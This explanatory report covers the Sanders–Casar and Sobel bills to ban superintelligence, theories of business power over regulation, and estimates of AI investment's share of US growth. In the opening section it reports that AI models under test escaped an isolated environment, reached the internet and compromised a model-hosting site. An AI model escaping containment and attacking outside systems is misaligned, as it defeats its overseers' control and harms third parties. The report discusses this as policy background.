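# AI investment, industry lobbying and the politics of banning superintelligence

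## What would a law banning superintelligence have to do, and who has proposed one?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. In September 2026, legislators in two countries introduced bills that would make building it a crime, but neither bill is law. In the United States, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

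Both bills would ban a kind of AI development on which some of the world's largest companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Shareholders have money in those companies, candidates take donations from them, and governments count on them for growth. How hard each group would fight a ban depends on what it forbids, and both bills forbid more than their titles suggest.

To train an AI model, a company uses large numbers of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text, code and images, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, currently those of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

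A law could restrict training a superintelligent system or only deploying it (putting it into use). If it covered only deployment, a company could still train such a system and keep it in its own data centre. Advocates of a ban think that would already be too late, and recent events give them some support. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A rule about deployment to customers would not have applied to those tests.

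So the law has to cover training. Legislators can't identify what they are banning the way they could name the chemical in a pesticide ban, because no superintelligent system exists, and the ban will have failed if one ever does. Both bills therefore also restrict earlier systems with traits that might lead to superintelligence. The drafters call these traits or inputs "precursors", and much of each bill's practical force comes from the precursor rules.

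A ban also differs from a pause in that only a new law can lift it, while a pause ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Earlier, in March 2026, Sanders had introduced a bill with only a pause, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The September bill contains both a ban and a pause, and press coverage often fails to distinguish them.

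### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the "forthcoming" bill on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. The definition of superintelligence changed in between. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction defines it as a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" (reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

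The second wording is narrower. The first might cover a model that equals a competent professional at a broad range of desk work, and one could argue that such models are already on sale. The second covers only models that do better than people in most domains. Neither document specifies a test, so someone would have to decide what counts as a domain, how many make "most", and whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert.

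A system also counts as superintelligent under the definition's second branch if it has the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This branch does not require general intelligence, so a system that was mediocre at most things but extraordinarily good at designing pathogens could meet it.

The bill permanently prohibits developing or deploying anything that meets its definition of superintelligence. It also prohibits systems with precursor characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill in a libertarian magazine, quotes these rules. Under the bill, a trait counts as a precursor if it "could lead to" superintelligence. Six such traits are named in the text, among them the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and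 the ability to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, even if the company deploys it only internally.

Reason argues from this that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies already have. The sponsors say in their own release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. The magazine also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

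This reading may be too broad, for two reasons. A court would apply the words of the statute, not the press release, and might hold that a model which does much of the work under a researcher's direction does not "automate" research. The sponsors would also have the new regulator supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could keep a model by removing the offending capability. That would help the companies, though perhaps not much, because a model's ability to find security holes is close to its ability to program well. Casar, however, seems to intend the bill to be broad. He said in the release that it would "immediately halt" the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans.

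The pause would instead depend on how much computation is used to train a system. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that it would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single arithmetical steps). The sponsors' summaries give no figure, so the number rests on Landes's account. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If the reported threshold is right, it is about half that amount, and every developer that trains at GPT-4's scale or above would have to stop.

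The pause would cover the whole frontier of the industry. The ban is aimed at a system that may not exist yet, but its precursor rules could also cover existing models. The rules have no size threshold in the passages Reason quotes, and the word "possess" would apply to a model that a company finished training long ago and now runs for paying customers. Even a company with no interest in superintelligence would have reason to oppose these rules, since they could apply to the products that bring in its revenue today.

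The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

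Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter. According to Reason, criminal liability extends to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who knowingly risked creating a forbidden system could therefore be guilty even without intending to create one.

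The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence. This answers, at least on paper, the objection that a ban in one country only moves the work to another, though the bill would not bind other countries.

### The Sobel bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of a risk of human extinction from superintelligence, wrote the British bill. Sobel brought it to Parliament as a private member's bill, meaning one from an MP who is not a minister, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or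 render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention human intelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes a nearly identical definition from the bill as Sobel introduced it, though other clauses may have changed between the draft and Parliament's version.

This definition depends on whether a system can defeat the state. It would ban an otherwise limited hacking system that could disable the police, but allow a system that beat every human at mathematics, law and medicine if it could not overcome the authorities. The approach avoids arguments about what intelligence is, and it fits Sobel's case for the bill, which presents superintelligence as a threat to national security. The drawback is that a prosecutor would have to show that a system *can* defeat the authorities, which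 is hard to prove before it has done so.

For its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* campaign, ControlAI worked with Sobel on an earlier proposal to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. The proposal defined superintelligence as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Escaping oversight is part of that definition, whereas the later bill's definition depends on the power to overcome particular institutions. That the same MP and organisation have put forward two definitions suggests how unsettled the concept still is in law.

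Because the main definition is hard to apply early, the draft regulates three kinds of precursor. One kind, precursor *resources*, covers measurable inputs, and the minister must name computing capacity as one of them. Designated suppliers would have to keep registers of who buys computing, how much and for what purpose, and all suppliers would have to report suspected offences. Banks have similar duties to watch for money laundering.

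Precursor *skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it with little real human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against material improvement in these skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding such behaviour during training.

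The precursor *accelerant* is automated AI research and development, which the draft bans outright. The offence requires AI systems that act with "material autonomy", meaning they set or substantially shape the aims and methods of the research without a person's approval before each important stage. A researcher could still use an AI assistant to write code for an experiment she designed and approved, but a company could not leave a group of AI agents to choose and run its experiments. Automated research is also first on the American list.

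The general offence covers intentionally developing superintelligence and also "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing it. The draft makes recklessness easier to prove by having the court presume a substantial risk where someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill. Suppose a company trains a better programming model and the model turns out to be much better at breaking into systems. The prosecution could rely on that presumption, but would still need to show that the company gave the risk too little thought or went ahead where a reasonable developer would have stopped. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code of practice is a defence to the intentional offence.

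An individual could receive a life sentence. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, plus further daily fines while the offence continued. The court must also order a convicted offender to forfeit what they used or produced, including model weights, source code, hardware and computing infrastructure. This material would then be destroyed unless it was needed as evidence. For investors, this may be the most alarming clause in either bill, because they could lose the data centre itself. The prohibitions also bind the Crown, so the government could not build the banned systems for its own use.

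### The route through Congress and Parliament

Landes gives the American bill's numbers as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and Reason's link to the official text confirms the Senate number. Both versions are in committee, where most bills die because the chair never schedules a vote on them. They also have very little time left, because they lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar would then have to introduce them again.

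They would do so in a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), and will control the committees from January. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors had asked for the bill to be a top Democratic priority if the party won Congress. A bill needs only a simple majority of 218 in the House. NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) cites an NBC News projection of at least 255 Democratic seats, so the leadership could lose about 37 of its own members and still pass a bill there.

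A ban would be harder to pass in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to advance (Sullivan, *Trump's Republicans win control of US Senate, make gains in House*). On 4 November 2026, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) counted 54 seats for the Democrats and aligned independents and 44 for the Republicans, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. If every Democrat and aligned independent voted for a ban, which is a generous assumption, the sponsors would still need six Republicans, or four if the Democrats won both undecided seats.

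President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". The remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and Common Dreams concluded that he did not know the technical meaning of the word. But he has resisted federal oversight of AI generally, and before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won Congress, adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which with full attendance is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. On the figures above, about 35 House Republicans and between 11 and 13 Republican senators would have to vote to override him. Unless Trump changes his mind, the broad bill has no apparent way to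 become law before his term ends in January 2029.

Casar appears to have drawn a similar conclusion. Reason reports that he told a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. This version of a ban is the most likely to pass, but it has no public text yet. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed back to the broad bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and, Reason notes, never defines it.

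In Britain, a bill's chances depend less on vote counts than on parliamentary time. The government controls most of the House of Commons' schedule and leaves private members' bills a limited number of Fridays, when opponents can block a bill by talking until time runs out. Pinsent Masons says such bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day Sobel presented his bill that ministers would not support it, though they were exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament listed the second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principle, for Friday 13 November 2026. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day. Without government time, it would have had almost no chance of going further.

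A ban on superintelligence could fail in Washington even if a determined majority wanted one. A British government with a majority in the Commons could probably pass a ban within a year, but the present government does not want to.

### Passing a ban and keeping it

A ban that passed would still have to last. In the United States, the obstacles to passing it would then help protect it, because repeal would also require the support of 60 senators and the president's signature. The British bill would have no such protection. Any later government with a working majority could repeal it by an ordinary Act, so a change of government might be enough to end the ban.

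Opponents could also undermine a ban in less visible ways than repeal. Congress funds federal departments through annual appropriations bills, and members who lacked the votes for repeal could refuse to fund the Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because the pause ends only when the department is working and has issued its rules, withholding money would prolong the pause, at least on paper. But it would make the permanent ban harder to enforce, because federal prosecutors would have no specialists to tell them what the companies were training. A president who disliked the law could weaken it more effectively by staffing the department with people who shared his view. They could quickly issue minimal rules, which would end the pause, and then never find that a system met the law's definition.

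Companies could also challenge a ban in court. American judges strike down criminal laws that are too vague to tell people what conduct is forbidden, and a defendant facing 20 years in prison over a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence would certainly argue that the law is too vague. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so companies there would challenge the regulations made under it. The ControlAI draft gives them several grounds for doing so. Before a minister can prescribe precautions for developers, she must publish her evidence that they are adequate and go no further than the threat requires, and she must review that assessment at least every six months.

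The draft also relies heavily on ministers' willingness to act. Its offences involving precursor skills and the accelerant cover only what ministers describe in regulations, so a minister who described them narrowly or slowly would limit those offences without Parliament amending the Act. The central ban on superintelligence would remain, but applying it would mean answering the difficult question of whether a system could overpower the state. Some of the draft's cross-references are also wrong. For example, the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to a subsection about the minister's duty to review her assessment. Government lawyers would normally correct such errors during a bill's passage, but a private member's bill without government support may never get that attention, and a company facing a fine of a tenth of its turnover would have good reason to look for them.

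## Why can an industry defeat a measure that most voters support?

A company threatened by a bill will pay lawyers to read it closely, while hardly any voters will read it, even those who think it would protect their lives. Political scientists have studied this imbalance for decades and disagree about where business gets its power. Some trace it to organisation and money. Others think governments avoid acting against business even when nobody lobbies them, because they need it to invest. There is also evidence that business loses much of its advantage once voters care about an issue.

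### Small groups with large stakes

People who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when all of them would gain, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A group usually lobbies for a collective good, which every member enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. Each member therefore does best by letting the others pay. In a group of millions, one person's contribution makes no visible difference anyway.

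Olson reasoned that one member of a group would pay for a whole campaign if that member's own gain exceeded the cost. This happens when F is greater than C/V, where F is the member's share of the group's gain, C is the cost of the campaign and V is the group's total gain.

Suppose, for example, that a ban would cost five AI companies $100 billion in profits, divided equally, and would be worth $2,000 to each of 100 million households, or $200 billion in all. The households would gain twice what the companies would lose. Suppose also that an effective campaign costs either side $100 million. Each company has a fifth of its group's stake, so any one of them would spend $100 million to save its own $20 billion. A household has only a hundred-millionth of its group's stake. If it gives $100, it pays for a millionth of the campaign, so even if the full campaign were certain to succeed, the household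 would get back only about a millionth of its $2,000, or a fifth of a cent.

Olson called a group like the five companies "privileged" and a group like the households "latent". A latent group organises only if its members receive a separate benefit for joining or face a penalty for staying out. Farmers joined the American Farm Bureau in its early years partly because members got priority access to a government-funded adviser. Most industries don't need such inducements because they contain few firms. Olson reported that 153 of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members.

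He also expected the largest member of a small group to pay more than its share, because it would fund the campaign even if the others gave nothing. If he was right, one or two companies or investors will probably fund most of the opposition to a ban.

But Olson's argument has limits that help a ban's supporters. He thought single industries were good at winning tariffs and tax loopholes, while business as a whole did poorly on questions that divided the entire country. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still could not stop measures it opposed. A ban on superintelligence is partly a narrow rule for one industry and partly a national question, so it is unclear from Olson's work whether the industry would win. He also considered his theory of little use for studying philanthropic organisations. A few wealthy donors who fear superintelligence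 could fund a group such as ControlAI without waiting for millions of households to contribute. Voting also takes so little effort that people do it without working out whether it is worthwhile, so a latent group can gather votes more easily than money.

### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few identifiable groups or on the population at large. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reviews the book in which Wilson developed the idea and lists the four kinds of politics that result. The examples below are from a Stanford GSB lecture slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

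| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing a tax loophole) |
| Costs fall on many | Client politics (rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

A superintelligence ban looks like entrepreneurial politics because a handful of AI developers and their suppliers would bear most of the immediate cost, while the benefit would go to everyone alive if superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors believe. Such measures are hard to pass because they face organised opposition from those who would lose and get little organised support from those who would benefit. They usually need a political entrepreneur, someone who builds a career or a cause on drawing public attention to the problem, and Sanders, Casar and Sobel have taken on that role.

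The ban's place in this scheme is uncertain. DeLong relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows how a policy's costs and benefits will be distributed, which is certainly true here. If superintelligence would have cured cancer, a ban would hurt every future cancer patient. If a ban made AI shares fall sharply, it would hurt everyone whose pension is invested in them. Either effect would move the ban towards majoritarian politics, and how voters classify it may matter more than how an economist would. AI companies therefore have good reason to talk about patients and pensions rather than their own profits, and the ban's supporters have good reason to talk about a few billionaires.

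Wilson also rejected the simple version of "capture" theory, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it regulates. He observed that officials are often most concerned with avoiding a catastrophe, and that their decisions depend on what they count as one. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration fears approving another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, more than letting patients die by approving a drug too late. Officials in a Department of Artificial Intelligence might similarly fear approving a dangerous model more than delaying a useful one. That would make the law more durable than its critics or supporters expect, at least under a president who backed it.

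### Power without lobbying

A business uses instrumental power when it spends money on lobbying, donations or advertising to influence a decision. It has structural power when governments fear losing its investment, and that fear can influence their decisions even if the business does nothing.

The sociologist Fred Block gave one of the clearest explanations in a 1977 essay, first published in the journal *Socialist Revolution* according to Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Doesn’t Rule — But It’s Got Veto Power* (2021). Block asked why governments in capitalist countries rarely attempt radical reform even though capitalists don't run them. In the essay, which Jacobin reprinted as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (2020), he answered that officials depend on economic growth, which depends on business confidence. Capitalists don't have to mobilise to block a reform, because officials already know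 that growth will suffer if confidence falls.

Suppose a government announces that it intends to prohibit superintelligence. Investors expect AI companies to earn less, so they sell shares, and a company that had planned a data centre cancels it. The investors don't need to coordinate or intend to punish the government, since each is only trying not to lose money. Construction jobs disappear, tax revenue falls, and voters blame the government. A finance minister who foresees this may persuade her colleagues to drop the ban before they announce it. Lobbying disclosures would not show why they dropped it, because no lobbyist was involved.

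The political scientist Charles Lindblom described the same process in an article called "The Market as Prison". Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) summarises his argument that many kinds of reform automatically trigger a punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy, and gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Lindblom thought that markets repress change but do not stop all of it. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's earlier phrase, the "privileged position of business", to the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

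The industry's structural power over a ban depends on what investors think the ban covers. They might ignore a law that applied only to a hypothetical future system. The Sanders–Casar bill, which covers much more, would give them more reason to sell. A narrower bill would reduce both the industry's structural power and its incentive to lobby.

The theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome. If a government abandons a ban, we can say it feared for business confidence, and if it passes one, we can say the circumstances were exceptional, since Block thought that wars and depressions loosen the constraint. A fair test requires deciding beforehand what counts as exceptional. A depression clearly would, and an AI system that killed thousands of people probably should too, because frightened officials would have a more urgent concern than growth.

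### When voters start to care

Both kinds of power seem to weaken when the public is paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan settled rules on corporate control, including who may take over a company. These rules matter a great deal to managers but interest almost nobody else, and managers largely got to write them. Culpepper attributed this to managers' lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, both of which he explicitly ranked above campaign donations. A politician who won't win votes by learning takeover law has little reason to contradict the people who already know it.

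Rules on executive pay also govern how companies run themselves, but executive pay makes voters angry, and Culpepper used it as his case of "noisy" politics. He summed up the book's finding in its last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is the weight voters give an issue when they decide how to vote, which is different from whether they support a measure. Someone can tell a pollster that she favours a ban and then vote entirely on the price of groceries, and a legislator who knows this can safely ignore her answer.

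Companies can also influence how much public attention an issue gets. Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021) introduced a set of articles which found that no policy area is noisy or quiet by nature, and that people make it one or the other. An AI company that expects to lose a public argument could try to keep the argument technical. Looking back after a decade in which populist politics had grown much louder, Culpepper concluded that quiet politics was "alive and well".

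A ban would have both noisy and quiet parts. Whether to allow machines that could overpower humanity is an easy question to understand, and it could attract a lot of public attention. Which precursor skills a minister lists in regulations, or how many staff Congress funds at a new department, would interest about as few voters as takeover law does. If Culpepper is right, the industry could lose the vote on a ban and then recover much of what it lost while officials write the rules.

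### How often American voters get the change they want

The best-known attempt to measure who influences US policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Gilens and Page. They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific policy change, and checked whether the government made that change within four years. For each question, they estimated support at the median income, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, to represent economic elites. They also counted the powerful interest groups and high-spending industries on each side, using logarithms so that each additional ally counted for less than the one before.

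Each of the three measures predicted policy when Gilens and Page tested it alone. When they put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for elites (0.76) and interest groups (0.56) hardly changed. The model's estimates are easier to grasp as probabilities, with the other two groups held neutral:

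| What changes | Chance that the government adopts the policy |
|---|---|
| Elite support rises from one in five to four in five | Rises from 18% to 45% |
| Interest groups go from strongly opposed to strongly in favour | Rises from 16% to 47% |
| Average citizens go from mostly against to mostly in favour | Stays at about 30% |

Business groups had nearly twice the estimated influence of mass-membership groups such as unions, mostly because about twice as many business groups took part in each issue. A single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group. This is mildly encouraging for a ban's supporters, who could recruit more organisations even if they can't match the industry's money.

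Bashir (2015) challenged the study on statistical grounds, and the study's own figures show some of its weaknesses. The preferences of average and affluent citizens have a correlation of 0.78, so the two groups usually want the same thing. A model can separate their influence only where they differ, and the result then depends heavily on how well the researchers measured each group's opinions and corrected for errors. If the estimate for average citizens is wrong, chance alone is unlikely to be the reason, because the standard error is only 0.08. A flaw in the measurements or in the form of the model is more plausible. All three measures together account for only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The study's "elites" had household incomes of around $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is closer to the income of a couple with two decent professional salaries than to that of an AI company's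 founder.

The study's simple counts, which don't depend on the model, may be more useful here. A change happened about 30% of the time when a narrow majority of the public wanted it, and about 43% of the time when at least 80% did. Even changes that both elites and interest groups strongly supported became policy only about 56% of the time. Gilens and Page blame a bias towards the status quo, which comes partly from the separation of powers described in section 1. Popular proposals usually fail in Congress, so the failure of a popular ban there is weak evidence of industry power.

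### What would show that the industry is winning

A better test is to look for the particular events that each theory would lead one to expect.

| Source of industry power | It is holding if... | It is failing if... |
|---|---|---|
| Easier organisation (Olson) | A few companies pay for most of the opposition, and the ban's supporters can't raise comparable sums | Supporters match the industry's spending, or win while spending far less |
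| Concentrated costs (Wilson) | The industry persuades voters that they would pay for the ban themselves | Politicians win votes by promising to impose the cost on AI companies |
| Instrumental power | Legislators drop the ban after AI money enters their races | Legislators whom the industry targets keep their position and their seats |
| Structural power (Lindblom, Block) | Governments cite lost investment and retreat before anyone campaigns | A government passes a ban during an investment boom, without a war, depression or AI disaster |
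| Low salience (Culpepper) | Bills die in committee, or weak rules follow a strong law, and few voters notice | The industry loses more often as voters give AI more weight |

Some of these observations would still be ambiguous. Companies tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them, so a legislator who takes AI donations and votes against a ban may have planned to vote that way anyway. A legislator who supported a ban and changed her mind after receiving the money would be stronger evidence of influence. Ministers can also oppose a ban because they think superintelligence is far off or would be good for the country. The British government could have refused to back Sobel's bill because it was worried about investment or because it disagreed with him. The reasons ministers give in public help only a little, because "this would cost jobs" is a respectable objection whether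 or not it is their real one.

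## How much economic growth comes from AI investment?

AI investment probably added between 0 and 0.6 percentage points to US economic growth in 2025, when the economy grew by about 2.2%. It has probably added more in 2026. People also cite much larger figures, and a legislator who believed them would expect a ban on superintelligence to cause a recession. The accuracy of these figures matters because the structural power described in section 2 depends on that kind of fear.

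### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, do most of the building. They are hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Their capital expenditure (capex) is their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts it at just over $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table uses Fitzgerald's figures, except for Microsoft's quarterly spending, which comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

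| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a period. In February, the investment firm Apollo calculated that the hyperscalers' planned capex of $646 billion would equal about 2% of US GDP (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). The companies' plans have since grown to about 2.3% of GDP on the same basis.

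CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports that Federal Reserve researchers estimated AI-related spending at roughly 20% of GDP over a year. That can't be right if the four biggest spenders' combined total is only 2.3% of GDP. The researchers were probably estimating AI's share of GDP *growth*, which is a much smaller amount than GDP itself.

Hyperscalers' capex is only a rough guide to AI investment in the United States, because they also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, for example, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). But hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres that someone else paid for, which their capex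 excludes.

National statistics avoid some of these problems. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, found that US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings had reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The boom, meaning the spending above that average, is therefore about 1.2% of GDP.

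The companies expect to spend more in 2027. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the rating agency Moody's thinks spending by six companies (these four plus Oracle and CoreWeave) could pass $1 trillion. But they are running short of cash. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest had $62 billion of free cash flow (the money left after running costs and capex) in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They will have to borrow more, and if lenders refuse, the boom could end before any legislature stops it.

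### Why spending is not the same as growth

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up what people, businesses, governments and foreigners spend on a country's output:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

GDP calculations subtract imports because the other terms, such as investment, already include them. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre in Ohio, $70 of it on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $70, so GDP rises by $30. That $30 is what Americans produced: the building, the cabling and the electricians' work. The imports don't reduce US output, because subtracting them only removes the $70 that investment had included.

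A 70% import share is high but plausible. Up to three-quarters of the investment in a data centre goes on computing components, and most of that money leaves the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025*. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research cited by Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. The Trump administration has largely exempted these products from its tariffs.

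Growth also depends on how much spending changes from one period to the next, so even a huge amount of investment adds nothing to growth if it stays the same. The next table continues the Ohio example over four years, with the import share fixed at 70%.

| Year | Spending | Imports | Domestic output | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $70 | $30 | |
| 2 | $150 | $105 | $45 | adds $15 |
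| 3 | $150 | $105 | $45 | none |
| 4 | $100 | $70 | $30 | subtracts $15 |

In year 3 the company spends more than it did in year 1 but adds nothing to growth. In year 4 it still spends $100 but reduces growth. Similarly, if US AI capex stayed at $730 billion a year, the construction workers would keep their jobs, but AI investment would no longer add to growth.

Economists calculate a spending category's contribution to GDP growth by multiplying its share of GDP in the previous period by its growth rate. If AI equipment is 2% of GDP and spending on it grows by 40%, it contributes 0.8 percentage points before subtracting imports. If 70% of the extra equipment comes from abroad, the net contribution is 0.24 points.

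### Estimates from zero to a third of growth

The national accounts have no line for AI, so every estimate of its contribution to growth depends on which categories the economist counts and which imports they subtract. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put the contribution for 2025 at "basically, zero" in an interview, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal. Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, told Edwards it was 0.3 points for the first three quarters. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gives the highest of these estimates for the year.

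Estimates that run into 2026 differ more. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the bank ING, attributes around a third of growth to the technology build-out. *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, finds almost no net effect in most quarters. The Federal Reserve staff's figures, reported by Axios, swing widely from quarter to quarter.

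| Estimate | Period | Contribution to growth | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "Basically, zero" | Imports offset the investment |
| Joseph Politano, an analyst cited by Tom's Hardware | 2025 | 0.2 points of 2.2% | Subtracts imports |
| Pantheon | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3 points of 2.5% | AI-related sectors |
| Morningstar | 2025 | 0.4 points, or 0.6 after correction | Includes buildings and AI services; the correction is for equipment missing from official data |
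| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 points (0.75 before imports) | Software, data centres, power and computers, less net computer imports |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points of 2.1% (1.18 before imports) | Same |
| Econbrowser | Quarters up to mid-2026 | Roughly zero, except in the second quarter of 2026 | Information equipment and software, less computer and chip imports |
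| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 36% of growth, which he rounds down to about a third | Computers, software and data centres, less net imports of computers and chips |

The estimates differ most for the first quarter of 2026, when Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI investment added 0.73 percentage points to growth and Econbrowser finds that it added about nothing. Econbrowser subtracts imported semiconductors as well as computers. Soto and colleagues subtract only computers and their parts, and they reduce that deduction because consumers buy some of the imports. They scale it by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods, which is an average across everything from factory machinery to toys. Data centres probably account for most of the recent surge in computer imports, so this method probably subtracts too little. Soto and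 colleagues also count the construction of data centres and power facilities, which Econbrowser omits.

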